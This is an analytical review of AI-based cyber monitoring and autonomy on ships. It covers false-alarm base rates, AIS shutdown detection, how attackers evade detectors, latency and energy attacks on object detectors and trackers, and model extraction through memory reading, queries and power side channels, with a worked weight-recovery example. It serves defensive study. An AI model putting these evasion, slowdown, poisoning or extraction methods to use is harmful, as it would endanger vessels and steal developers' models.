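A missed alarm lets an intruder keep copying files or a fishing vessel keep filling its hold. A false alarm mostly wastes someone's time, but it does much more harm when it triggers an action, such as sending a patrol aircraft or cutting a network connection. Vaarandi, Tsiopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Cyber Security Monitoring in Maritime*, describe a 2013 method for a US Navy network that restricted traffic when it detected network flooding. It sometimes restricted legitimate traffic too, so an integrity failure in the monitoring method caused an availability failure for the ship.

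Hostile records are rare, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 records a day, of which 100 are hostile. The detector catches 99% of the hostile records and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of hostile records, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate,

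$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies the same detector to four mixtures of a million records.

| Hostile records | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 495,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 1 | about 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Researchers often test on mixtures like the one in the first row because a balanced set is convenient for training. The same detector has an F1 of 0.99 there and about 0.17 in the third row. In the third row, catching all 100 hostile records raises the share of real alarms only from 9.0% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% raises it to almost 50%.

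A rate of 9%, or one real attack in every eleven alarms, is acceptable if missing an attack is more than about ten times as bad as making a pointless check. That is plausible when the check is a glance at a log, but less so when it is a patrol flight. The number of alarms also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence in Maritime Cybersecurity*, Cichocki cites a count of 9 billion security events on 1,998 vessels in the second half of 2024, or about 24,500 per vessel per day. The count comes from Marlink, a company that sells security services to shipowners. At that volume, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would give each crew about one false alarm an hour, and a team ashore watching the whole fleet would get about 49,000 a day. Vaarandi and colleagues note that large numbers of unimportant alerts already exhaust analysts in ordinary security centres, and they found no research on ranking alerts for maritime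 centres.

Counting single records may overstate the problem. If all 100 hostile records belong to one attack, the operator needs an alarm on only one of them. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the detection rate to 5% and the false-alarm rate to 0.001%. The operator then gets about five true alarms and ten false ones that day, and if misses are independent, the chance of missing the entire attack is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. But misses can share a cause. A camera can miss the same buoy in every frame, and an attacker who finds one record that passes can send a hundred like it.

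### Ships that stop broadcasting

*Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (Bernabé, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2023) has the advantage of using real data on a large scale, about 4 billion messages that Norwegian satellites collected in 2020. The study contains no simulated attacks.

A gap in a ship's messages is, by itself, weak evidence that the ship deliberately stopped transmitting. Satellites pass out of range, bad weather interferes, and transmissions from the many ships in a satellite's view collide. Nobody had labelled which gaps were deliberate, so the researchers trained a model to predict from a ship's last 25 messages whether another would arrive within ten minutes. If the model predicts a message and none arrives, the system raises an alarm. If the model predicts no message, the system treats the gap as ordinary.

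The model correctly predicted whether a message would be received 99.5% to 99.8% of the time. In a test on 4.5 million tracks, half of them followed by a gap of more than ten minutes, it raised 8,868 alarms, each for a message it expected but that never came. The accuracy score counts every alarm as a mistake, so a correctly detected shutdown lowers the score. Bernabé and colleagues say that the accuracy concerns message reception, not shutdowns, and that they can't tell what proportion of the alarms is real.

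They looked for supporting evidence in the alarms and found a cluster from around 50 fishing vessels that each went silent 10 to 20 times over the year next to Argentina's exclusive economic zone. A 2021 report by the conservation group Oceana described the same behaviour. This is good evidence that the method can find real shutdowns, but we can infer little from it about the other alarms. Even if all 500 to 1,000 of those disappearances were among the 8,868 alarms, they would make up only about 6% to 11%.

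The operator can shorten the waiting time to get faster results, but this leaves many more gaps to judge. In the February data, gaps of more than one minute were ten times as common as gaps of more than an hour. The researchers chose a ten-minute wait after consulting maritime experts.

### Simulated attacks on tracks, engines and weapons

Kanumuri and colleagues tested their prototype entirely on simulated attacks, which they inserted into vessel tracks and simulated engine data.

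| Data | Anomalies detected | False alarms per hour | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel track | 94.2% | 0.14 | 5–8 minutes |
| Fuel and engine temperature | 92.8% | 0.12 | under 4 minutes |
| Compass | 90.3% | 0.16 | 6–10 minutes |

If the three monitors raise their alarms at different times, their low false-alarm rates still add up to about ten false alarms a day on each ship. The table lists results for each model separately but not for the combined score, which is the main idea of the design. Some of the attacks were easy to detect. The anomalies in the engine data include fuel readings that drop abruptly to zero, which a fixed limit would catch without AI. An attacker trying to hide a fuel leak would presumably use more plausible readings.

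*Assuring Safe Navigation and Network Operations of Autonomous Ships*, by Rivas, Stevens and colleagues, describes a 2024 simulation of a warship in which AI monitors could intervene as well as raise alarms. One monitor compared the ship's actual heading with the heading the monitor predicted, and could take over or stop the ship. Under a simple autopilot, the ship collided in nine of ten scenarios without this monitor and in two with it. A second monitor checked the power system and weapons for signs of tampering. When the researchers falsified the ship's position or speed, the monitors stopped the ship in all ten runs.

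Stopping counts as a success in this experiment, but it also gives an attacker an easy way to immobilise a warship. None of the ten runs without an attack led to a security stop, but ten runs are too few to rule out a false-stop rate as high as 26% per run at the usual 95% confidence level.

The security monitor recognised about 98.5% of 2,493 simulated compromises. It recognised all 1,000 power cases, which raises the average, but missed 38 of the 252 cases in which the weapon was loading. Every case was a compromise, so the test did not measure false alarms. Rivas and colleagues call the study work in progress and claim only to have shown that such a simulator and its monitors are feasible.

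### Network and machinery data

Researchers often test maritime network detectors on data unrelated to ships. Vaarandi and colleagues review ten studies of these detectors, six of which used general data sets. One of these data sets, TON-IoT, contains traffic from consumer devices. Much of a ship's navigation data travels in NMEA messages, a format that marine instruments share, so a high score on smart-home traffic does not show how well a detector will handle data from a gyrocompass. Most of the other four studies used simulations or laboratory data.

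A few of the reviewed studies tested under conditions closer to those on real ships. One 2021 study trained a detector of false GPS signals on data from a simulator and a small boat, though not a cargo ship. It carried out the attack by transmitting a false signal to a real GPS receiver. The study reported high precision and recall, and the detector ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

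Another 2021 study used engine data from a new cargo ship. The researchers used data from the first week at sea for training, assuming it was free of attacks, and data from the second half of the first year for testing. Their graphs cover about three and a half days and show sudden changes in the readings, but the study does not establish whether an attack or ordinary navigation caused them. Unlike VessiGuard's data, these readings are real but have no labels showing which ones came from attacks.

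Machinery readings also reveal an attack only after it has affected the machinery. In a test on a ship's propulsion system, a network scan and an attempt to flood the network did not affect the propulsion, so neither left a trace in its data. Only an attack that stopped and restarted the controller had a clear effect, and the published result covers five minutes. Vaarandi and colleagues found that machinery detectors generally do not distinguish an attack from an ordinary fault, so even after a correct alarm, the crew may not know whether to isolate the network or fit a spare part.

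### Evasion and false data

An attacker who knows about the detector can shape hostile traffic to look normal. With an adversarial image, the attacker limits how much each pixel may change. Here the limit is the alarm threshold:

$$\max_{x'} H(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x')<\tau$$

where $H$ is the harm that the altered record $x'$ does and $s$ is its anomaly score. Suppose someone drags a ship's reported position sideways at 0.2 knots. In ten minutes the error grows by about 60 metres, which could pass for a current. After ten hours it is two nautical miles. An intruder can likewise copy ten gigabytes at one megabyte a minute, hidden in ordinary traffic, in about a week. The detector still does some good in these cases, because staying below the threshold costs the attacker time.

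Amro and colleagues, whose work appears in the same review, recommend monitoring how often NMEA messages arrive, since some attacks change the rate. An attacker who knows about this check can easily pass it by replacing each genuine message with one false message, which leaves the rate unchanged.

None of the three studies described in detail above measures evasion. Kanumuri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed to mislead their models. Bernabé and colleagues acknowledge that a vessel imitating standard behaviour perfectly would be very hard to detect. Rivas and colleagues generated their false positions pseudo-randomly and did not adapt them to the monitor.

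*Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* (2022) tests attacks designed to look realistic on a laboratory copy of a ship's systems with a commercial radar display. Malware drew a false vessel on the display and moved it along a believable track. It could also inject matching AIS messages, so an officer comparing the radar with AIS would find that they agreed. A detector based on fixed rules still caught all the attacks. Its rules included the antenna's performance standards and the radar protocol's specification, which a believable track alone does not satisfy. However, the same researchers designed both the attacks and the rules, so the test does not show whether the detector would catch an attacker who had studied the rules.

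The AIS trick exposes a more general weakness of surveillance models, which treat ships' own broadcasts as evidence. Crews type a ship's name and identity number into the transponder by hand, and Bernabé and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.5% to 2% of identity numbers are in use on more than one ship. Consistency checks catch crude false reports, such as two messages sent ten minutes apart that place a ship 30 nautical miles further on, which would require a speed of 180 knots. Iphar and colleagues, also in the review, wrote more than 900 such rules and ran them on about 24 million real messages. The system flagged all four anomalous cases that they describe in detail, but they did not measure its false-alarm rate.

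A false track with plausible speeds and turns passes such checks. It also evades the shutdown detector, because the ship never stops broadcasting. Radar or satellite images can reveal the false position, unless the attacker controls those too.

### Changes of route and equipment

A detector trained on past traffic can raise false alarms when a ship's equipment or route changes. Suppose the crew in the base-rate example installs a new radar whose harmless messages make up 1% of the traffic, and the detector flags them all. That adds about 10,000 false alarms a day, and the share of alarms that are real falls from 9% to below 1%. A change of route can likewise cause false alarms in a track monitor. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data, but if an intruder is already in the network, the model may learn to treat the intruder's traffic as normal.

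Bernabé and colleagues measured this drift for their AIS model. Trained once on January data, it averaged 99.67% accuracy over the rest of the year, compared with 99.75% for a model retrained every month. They conclude that frequent retraining is unnecessary. The model works largely with relative times and distances, which probably helps. But the result concerns message reception rather than shutdowns, and it describes the combined traffic of tens of thousands of ships, where one ship's new route has little effect on overall accuracy. A detector aboard a single vessel does not benefit from this averaging.

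For onboard networks, Vaarandi and colleagues found no study that tested drift on data spanning several months. One method continuously updates its model, but its designers did not specifically test the updating. According to *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026), industrial control systems on ships usually stay in service for 15 to 20 years. This should keep their traffic fairly regular, which suits an anomaly detector, but it also means that known weaknesses stay in place for years.

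### Whether high scores carry over to ships

Kanumuri and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not capture the complexity and noise of real conditions at sea, and that they have not tested the system on a bridge or measured how false alarms would affect the crew. They argue that simulated data suffice for a proof of concept, and they plan trials on working vessels and tests with adaptive attacks. This is a fair defence of the prototype, but it gives a shipowner no reason to expect 94% at sea. Bernabé and colleagues have stronger evidence, because an independent report confirmed the Argentine cluster.

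Two reviews suggest that the problem is widespread. Vaarandi and colleagues compare 24 detection methods, of which eight were reported without standard measures such as precision and recall. Only five were assessed for the computing resources they need, which matters on a ship with little hardware to spare. In *Artificial Intelligence in Maritime Cybersecurity*, Miller, Durlik and colleagues (2025) counted 401 conference papers and 261 journal articles in the field and infer that many of the models have yet to reach large-scale use. They also list scarce data and attacks on the models as unsolved problems. The data are improving. Recent studies have published maritime datasets for GPS spoofing, radar manipulation and underwater networks, so others can at least repeat the tests.

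The claim that high scores carry over has little support for onboard networks. The AIS study supports a narrower claim, that a model can keep predicting real messages well for months after training. False-alarm rates would be easier to estimate than detection rates, because they mainly require ordinary traffic, while measuring detection requires attacks, which are rare and risky to stage on a working ship. A shipowner could run a detector for several months without alerting the crew, through a change of route and a refit, and count the false alarms it would have raised.

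## Timing studies of missed response deadlines

The accuracy scores above do not measure response time, but a vessel that correctly identifies another craft can still hit it if it does so too late.

### From sensor to manoeuvre

Two craft approach each other at a combined 40 knots, or 20.6 metres a second. One is an uncrewed vessel whose camera can first detect the other at 500 metres, 24.3 seconds before contact. The vessel needs 15 seconds to turn clear, so it must start turning within 9.3 seconds. In general, the deadline is

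$$D=\frac{R}{v}-t_m$$

where $R$ is the detection range, $v$ the closing speed and $t_m$ the time the manoeuvre takes.

Those 9.3 seconds have to cover image capture, detection, tracking and the choice of a manoeuvre. Tracking takes the longest in this example. A single image shows the other craft's position but not its movement, so the tracker has to link detections from successive frames to work out where the craft is heading. If it needs ten frames at 0.2 seconds each, tracking takes 2 seconds. That leaves 7.3 seconds of slack, assuming the other steps take almost no time.

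If each frame takes three times as long, the tracker needs 6 seconds and the vessel still turns in time. If each takes ten times as long, the tracker needs 20 seconds to produce a correct track, and by then the two craft are 88 metres apart and 4.3 seconds from contact.

Fog shortens the deadline, as silt did for the cable vessel. If the detector first finds the other craft at 400 metres, the vessel has only 4.4 seconds to respond, and even the threefold slowdown leads to a collision.

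To guarantee that a system meets its deadline, engineers need its worst-case execution time, the longest the program can take on a given chip for any permitted input. An average is not enough, because even if 99% of frames finish in time, a camera running at 30 frames a second produces a late one about every three seconds. The core of most neural networks has fairly predictable timing, because it performs the same operations on an image of empty sea as on one of a crowded harbour. The steps after it are less predictable, because their work depends on how many objects the network reports. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026), a survey of the field, notes that most attack studies find slow inputs without establishing a true maximum. The worst case may therefore be slower than anything those studies measured.

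### Delays without an attacker

Ordinary crowding may slow trackers less than one would expect. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) timed trackers on road scenes, using a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. One tracker took 2.26 milliseconds per frame when the detector reported about six objects, and 3.06 milliseconds when a different detector reported about 23.

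Some trackers are slow in any scene. BoT-SORT can correct for camera movement, which would be useful on a rolling vessel, but the correction takes about 12 to 21 milliseconds per frame. With it switched on, the system missed a 33-millisecond deadline in 6% to 70% of frames, depending on the detector. These misses occurred under an attack that slowed the system by only about 1%, so it would have a timing problem even without the attack.

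The Jetson tests used fixed clock speeds, so their results don't include the slowdown from overheating, which can happen in a sealed housing on a sunny deck. Halving the clock speed can roughly double the computing time. Other programs on the same chip, such as a mapping task that starts halfway through a survey, also compete for the processor and memory. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a defence, gives heat and competing programs as reasons not to treat a slow response as a sign of attack.

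A vessel that sends difficult images to a larger model ashore also depends on its radio link, and waiting times rise steeply as a link fills up. In the simplest queueing model, where images arrive at random and take random times to send, the average delay is

$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

where $\mu$ is the number of images the link can carry per second and $\lambda$ is the number the vessel sends. If the link can carry ten and the vessel sends five, the average delay is 0.2 seconds. If fog makes the onboard model less confident and the vessel sends 9.5, the delay is 2 seconds.

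An attacker can produce the same effect on purpose. The survey describes an attack called GateDrain, which altered images to lower the confidence of the model on the device. The share of images the model passed to a cloud server rose from 46.3% to 99.9%. In a case study of a server near full capacity, the 99th-percentile response time for other users' requests became 2.26 to 12.8 times as long.

### How latency attacks add work

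Most latency attacks make a model produce more intermediate results, such as suspected objects, than it would for a normal input of the same size. A single image can therefore cause a delay, whereas an attacker who floods a network needs a large volume of traffic. Gu and colleagues distinguish the step that is overloaded from the method used to overload it. An altered image, poisoned training data and flipped bits can all overload the same step.

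In many detectors, that step is non-maximum suppression (NMS). A network often reports one boat several times, in slightly different boxes. NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. It has to compare boxes in pairs, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, approximate its time as

$$T_{\text{NMS}}\approx\begin{cases}T_{\text{base}} & \text{if } C\le N\\ \alpha C^2 & \text{if } C>N\end{cases}$$

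where $C$ is the number of candidate boxes, and $T_{\text{base}}$, $N$ and $\alpha$ depend mainly on the hardware. Up to $N$ boxes, fixed overheads hide the cost. Beyond that, twice as many boxes take four times as long. The attacker alters the image so that thousands of patches of background score high enough to count as candidates.

A tracker compares each track with each new detection, so $M$ tracks and $N$ detections require $M\times N$ comparisons. The time needed to choose the best set of matches can grow with up to the cube of the larger number. Trackers keep lost tracks for some time in case the object reappears. If a tracker keeps them for $R$ frames and receives at most $D_{\max}$ detections per frame, false detections can raise the number of tracks to about $R D_{\max}$ and the number of comparisons to about $R D_{\max}^2$. For example, a tracker that receives five detections per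 frame and keeps lost tracks for four frames can reach about 20 tracks and 100 comparisons, while two real objects need only four comparisons. Limiting the detections per frame slows this growth but does not stop tracks from accumulating.

Some attacks increase the work inside the network itself. Many units output zero, and some specialised chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. If $s$ is the share of zeros, the remaining work is roughly proportional to $1-s$, so an attack that lowers $s$ from 60% to 20% roughly doubles the work. Ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip individual zeros, so this attack would have little effect on them.

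Other networks save time with early exits, which are extra outputs partway through. If the network is already confident at one of these exits, it stops there. With a share $p_k$ of images leaving at exit $k$ after time $T_k$, the average time is

$$\bar{T}=\sum_k p_kT_k$$

An attack lowers an early-exit network's confidence so that every image passes through all the layers. The survey reports that one such attack, DeepSloth, removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of early exits. But the processing time cannot exceed that of the full network. A designer who sets the deadline by the full network's time therefore still gets answers on time under attack, while one who relies on the average time may not.

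### Experiments on small computers

Chen and colleagues tested their attack using everyday photographs on a Jetson NX, which is older and less powerful than the AGX Orin. Most altered images produced more than 20,000 candidates. The average time per image rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds when every image in a stream was altered, and to 81 milliseconds when a quarter were.

Later tests cast doubt on how widely this works. According to the survey, Monteuuis and colleagues tried Overload and three similar attacks on 15 YOLO models and found that attacks built for one version or size did not work on another. They also estimated that NMS on a graphics processor would stay within limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds, partly because newer models pass on fewer candidates, up to 8,000 for YOLOv8 compared with 25,000 for YOLOv5. On an ordinary processor, attacks on YOLOv5 could still reach 2 seconds.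 The estimate fits poorly with the 230 milliseconds on the Jetson NX, so the device and settings probably make a large difference.

Some newer detectors avoid NMS, so TrackFlood attacks the tracker that processes their output. The detector takes the same time, but it reports many objects that aren't there, and the tracker has to match them all. In the main attack, the attacker computes one fixed pattern in advance and adds it to every frame. With changes of at most 8 out of 255 brightness steps, the attack slowed the whole system by a factor of 1.09 to 1.47 with ByteTrack, a common tracker, and caused no missed deadlines. With changes of 32 steps, the worst slowdown was 13.54-fold.

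The TrackShield tests include a much stronger attack on ByteTrack, based on the earlier SlowTrack method. This attack raised the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7.

| Attack | Detector and tracker | Device | Slowdown | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | YOLOv5s, no tracker | Jetson NX | 10× | No deadline set |
| SlowTrack method | YOLOX-S, ByteTrack | Jetson AGX Orin | 43× for tracking, 4.5× overall | All, at 50 ms |
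| TrackFlood, 8 steps | YOLOv10-n, ByteTrack | Jetson AGX Orin | 1.47× overall | None, at 33 ms |
| TrackFlood, 32 steps | YOLOv10-n, OC-SORT | Jetson AGX Orin | 13.54× overall | All, at 33 ms |

The two large slowdowns on the AGX Orin came from attackers with few restrictions. In the TrackShield test, the attacker could change each frame by any amount and needed 220 optimisation steps for every pair of frames. The attack also cut a tracking score that penalises misses, false tracks and swapped identities from 57.2 to 1.1, so the output was wrong as well as late. Both papers assume that the attacker can change pixels between the camera and the detector. Someone with that much access could often freeze or blank the picture instead, although a subtle attack might go unnoticed for longer.

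The original *SlowTrack* (2023) reports that simulated road vehicles crashed in 95% of cases under attack, but says it is unclear whether the method works in the physical world. *SlowPerception* (2024) comes closer to a physical test. A projector cast patterns into a driving environment, and the recorded video delayed perception by 2.5 seconds on average. If each of the ten frames in the closing-speed example took that long, the tracker would need 25 seconds. At sea, a projector would need a suitable surface, such as a hull or harbour wall, because projected patterns show up poorly on open water.

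An attack can also persist from one image to the next. The survey describes a fault attack that changed 31 bits of a detector's parameters and added as much as 71.6 milliseconds of delay, a 20-fold increase. Image filters cannot detect such an attack because it leaves nothing suspicious in the image.

All of these experiments used road scenes, pedestrians or everyday photographs, and none attacked a maritime system. A maritime demonstration may exist elsewhere, but here the risk to vessels is inferred from work on other systems. The software is similar, at least in underwater object detection. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 11 of 12 underwater detectors used NMS, though it dates from 2021.

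Test results conflict on whether these attacks work better in crowded scenes. TrackFlood generally caused larger slowdowns in crowded road scenes. In the TrackShield tests, however, the SlowTrack method multiplied the number of tracks by 82 to 201 in six pedestrian videos but by only 1.2 in the most crowded one. It is therefore unclear how well either attack would work on an open sea with two ships in view. Vessels often have longer deadlines than cars, but that advantage shrinks at 40 knots.

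### Energy drain

An attack can end a mission without causing a missed deadline if it drains the battery. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) notes that some attacks gradually raise energy use over long periods. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, showed that someone who controls part of a model's training can make it use more energy on every input. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, energy use rose by up to 57% in a simulation of a specialised chip, while accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. Altering individual images has less effect. One study found that it raised image classifiers' energy use by at most about 3%.

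What this does to a vessel depends on how much of its power goes to the AI. With a battery of $E$ watt-hours, an AI chip that normally draws $P_{\text{AI}}$ watts and other equipment that draws $P_0$, the endurance in hours is

$$t=\frac{E}{P_0+kP_{\text{AI}}}$$

where $k$ is the factor by which the attack raises the chip's power use. An underwater vessel with a 2,000 watt-hour battery, 80 watts for propulsion and other equipment, and 20 watts for the AI lasts 20 hours. If an attack raises the AI's share by 57%, the vessel lasts about 18 hours. If it turns for home after ten hours, as planned, it stops two hours short. A battery monitor that turns it back earlier saves the vessel but leaves the survey unfinished.

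The same attack would cause a larger loss in a seabed sensor that uses 1.5 of its 2 watts for AI, cutting its endurance by 30%. For very efficient chips, however, a percentage can exaggerate the problem. The survey cites an attack that added an estimated 808 microjoules per inference to an event-based network, which processes changes in a scene instead of full frames. At one inference a second, this adds only about 7 watt-hours a year.

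### When a slowdown causes a system failure

A large slowdown in one step may have little effect on the whole system. If a step takes a share $f$ of the normal time and an attack makes it $A$ times slower, Gu and colleagues give the overall slowdown as

$$A_{\text{total}}=1+f(A-1)$$

This assumes that the steps run one after another and that nothing else changes. With a normal response time $T$ and a deadline $D$, the system is late only if

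$$A>1+\frac{D/T-1}{f}$$

In the closing-speed example, $D$ is 9.3 seconds and $T$ is 2 seconds. If matching detections to tracks takes 10% of $T$, the vessel misses its deadline only when that step becomes more than 37.5 times slower. The TrackFlood attack at 8 brightness steps slowed ByteTrack itself about twofold, so the vessel would still meet its deadline. The 43-fold slowdown from the SlowTrack method would raise the total to about 10.4 seconds, just over a second too late.

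The attack may never reach the required factor, because limits in the software or the network's design cap the amount of work. But a limit can also cause the system to give no answer instead of a late one. The survey cites tests of an attack on a chain of models protected by limited buffers and confidence thresholds. The attack left a choice between almost stopping the system and discarding 96.7% of its data.

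Queues can make even the threefold slowdown dangerous. Suppose the camera delivers a frame every 0.2 seconds, but the tracker now needs 0.6 seconds to process each one. If the software drops the frames it has no time for, the tracker always works on a recent frame and confirms the other craft after 6 seconds, provided it can still match detections across the longer gaps. If the software queues every frame instead, the delay grows by 2 seconds for each second of attack, so a frame that arrives after ten seconds waits 20 seconds. With the queue, an attack that begins 1.7 seconds before the other craft comes into range is enough to make the vessel turn too late.

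With the right fallback, the uncrewed vessel can turn in time even after the tenfold slowdown. Suppose both craft are travelling at 20 knots, and the uncrewed vessel drops to 5 knots as soon as its tracker becomes slow, before the other craft comes into range. The closing speed falls to 25 knots and the time to contact rises to 38.9 seconds. If the turn still takes 15 seconds, 23.9 seconds remain for the tracker, which needs 20. But a vessel that steers with a rudder will probably take longer to turn at the lower speed.

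A slowdown alone is therefore weak evidence of danger. A buyer also needs to know the deadline, the normal response time, the share of time each step takes, whether frames can queue, and what the vessel does when an answer is late.

### Work budgets, timeouts and watchdogs

A work budget limits how much work a step may receive. Capping the candidates that enter non-maximum suppression (NMS) limits the work NMS does, while capping the detections that leave it limits the work passed to the tracker but usually comes too late to speed up NMS.

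For NMS, a generous cap might cost little in normal conditions. One of Chen and colleagues' altered images produced 4,098 candidates and took only 18.7 milliseconds, compared with 16.4 for a typical unaltered image. The unaltered images they list had at most 234 candidates. A cap of 4,000 would therefore have removed most of the slowdown and left those images untouched. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, nevertheless point out that a single good limit is hard to choose for different uses. They calculate how many candidates a device can process in the time left after the network has run:

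$$\alpha\frac{C^2}{S}+\beta\frac{C}{B}<T_{\text{frame}}-T_{\text{network}}$$

$S$ is the processor's speed at comparing boxes, $B$ is the speed of data transfer between the graphics processor and the main processor, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. They then train the detector on attacked images so that it produces fewer false candidates. On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second. The training avoids discarding candidates by number, but it reduces accuracy somewhat on normal images.

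A cap on the number of candidates can exclude real objects. Software normally keeps the candidates with the highest scores, and an attack that creates false objects works by raising their scores. If thousands of false objects score 0.9, the software can drop a small boat that scores 0.4. The output then arrives on time but omits the boat, so the cap has replaced a missed deadline with a misclassification.

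Tight caps also discard detections of real objects when there is no attack. In the TrackFlood tests, a limit of ten detections per frame reduced the overall slowdown for one detector from 1.08 to 1.01, but kept only 42% of the detections in unaltered images. The small gain in speed does not justify that loss, since the attack caused no missed deadlines. Gu and colleagues did not check the detections against real objects, so some of those discarded may have been false.

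TrackShield limits how many tracks and detections the tracker compares, and deletes tracks that look suspicious. Against the SlowTrack attack, it cut the tracking time from 139.90 to 6.27 milliseconds and the share of missed 50-millisecond deadlines from 100% to 0.7%. In normal conditions, it lowered the tracking score by about one point. Under attack, however, the average number of tracks fell to 1.8, compared with 20.5 in normal conditions. In one test, the strictest mode was active on 341 of 400 frames and deleted all 1,361 tracks that began in them, real or false. A craft that came into range during such an attack would never get a lasting track. Gu and colleagues say the defence is meant to keep the tracker responsive, not to restore its accuracy fully.

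A timeout stops a calculation after a fixed time. It is simple and doesn't require guessing the number of objects, but the software has to handle the unfinished result. Chen and colleagues describe systems that process images in batches and skip the rest of a batch once time runs out, so one altered image can make a vessel's system skip several good ones. They also note that the limit must be set separately for each type of hardware.

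A watchdog is a separate timer that starts a fallback if it does not receive a regular signal from the software, so it can slow or stop the vessel even when the main program has frozen. However, an attacker who can delay the tracker can then stop the vessel at will, much as false position data stopped the simulated warship. Slowing down first, and stopping only if the delay continues, reduces this risk. The watchdog should also check when the camera took the image behind each answer, because a tracker with a long queue can send a regular signal while working on images that are 20 seconds old.

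## Bench experiments on theft of the trained model

Neither accuracy tests nor watchdogs reveal that someone has copied a model. Researchers have extracted models from microcontrollers and small graphics processors in the laboratory. Most of those models were tiny, and attacks on larger ones usually stopped after the first layer or two.

### What a thief gains

A model's weights often cost far more to develop than its architecture, because developers tend to start from a public design, as Lee and Lee did with YOLOv5. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) list a proprietary data set, powerful computers and custom training methods among the resources that go into a modern network. For a mine detector, the data set is probably the largest expense, since someone has to record sonar images at sea and experts have to label them. A rival who copies the trained weights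 benefits from those images without needing access to them.

An uncrewed vessel carries the complete model with it, and nobody is aboard to stop whoever finds or captures it.

How close the copy must be depends on what the thief wants it for. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish accuracy, which means doing the job well, from fidelity, which means giving the same answers as the original, including the same mistakes. Two buoy detectors that are each right on 90% of images will agree on only 80% if they fail on different ones. A rival with a product to sell needs accuracy, while an attacker looking for the original's weak points needs fidelity.

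### Three routes to a copy

| Route | Access needed | Usual result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading storage or memory | The device itself, or control of the computer that runs the model | Exact copy | Encryption |
| Querying the model | A way to submit many inputs and see the answers | A copy that behaves alike | Too few or too vague answers |
| Side channels | The device itself, or a program or circuit on the same chip | Anything from a few weights to a close copy | Noise and the depth of the network |

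If the weights are unencrypted in flash memory, anyone who can open the vessel and connect to the memory can copy them exactly. Encrypting the flash helps, but the processor must decrypt the weights before using them, and a large model's weights are held in separate memory chips while it runs. Lee and colleagues describe cold-boot attacks, which exploit the fact that these chips retain data for a while after losing power. The attacker restarts the device abnormally, or moves the memory chip to another machine, and reads the remaining data. An attacker can also tap the connection between memory and processor, unless both are in one package. An intruder who takes full control of the host computer over the network may be able to read the model without physical access to the vessel.

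In a query attack, the attacker submits inputs to a model, records the outputs and trains a new model to reproduce them. Coqueret and colleagues tried this as a baseline for their own method, using random inputs and seeing only the top label for each. The copy agreed with the original on 21.1% of test images, compared with about 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. An attacker with realistic pictures of ships would probably do much better. But an attacker at sea may see only whether the vessel turns, and at one observation a minute, collecting 10,000 would take about a week.

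### Recovering a weight from power measurements

Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by secret weights and adds up the products. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, write the running sum as

$$z_{i+1}=w_i x_i+z_i,\qquad z_0=0$$

where $x_i$ is an input and $w_i$ its weight. The chip stores each sum in binary, and its power use depends partly on how many of the bits are ones, or on how many bits change when a new sum overwrites the old one. The attacker can't see the sum, but can calculate what it would be for each possible weight and predict the power use from that.

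In this made-up example, the secret weight is 3, and the attacker has one power reading for each of four inputs. Multiplying the inputs by 3 gives 3, 9, 15 and 21. In binary, these are 11, 1001, 1111 and 10101, which contain two, two, four and three ones.

| | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 | Input 7 | Correlation with measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured power | 7.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 7.9 | |
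| Number of ones if the weight is 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Number of ones if the weight is 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −0.08 |
| Number of ones if the weight is 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Number of ones if the weight is 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.31 |

With $h_j$ as the predicted number of ones for input $j$ and $p_j$ as the measured power, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j (h_j-\bar h)(p_j-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (h_j-\bar h)^2\,\sum_j (p_j-\bar p)^2}}$$

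The attacker keeps the guess with the highest correlation. Here 3 and 6 tie, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. The attacker can break the tie at the next weight, because adding the second product to $3x$ or $6x$ gives sums with different bits. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the first weight alone can be unreliable and suggests attacking the first two together.

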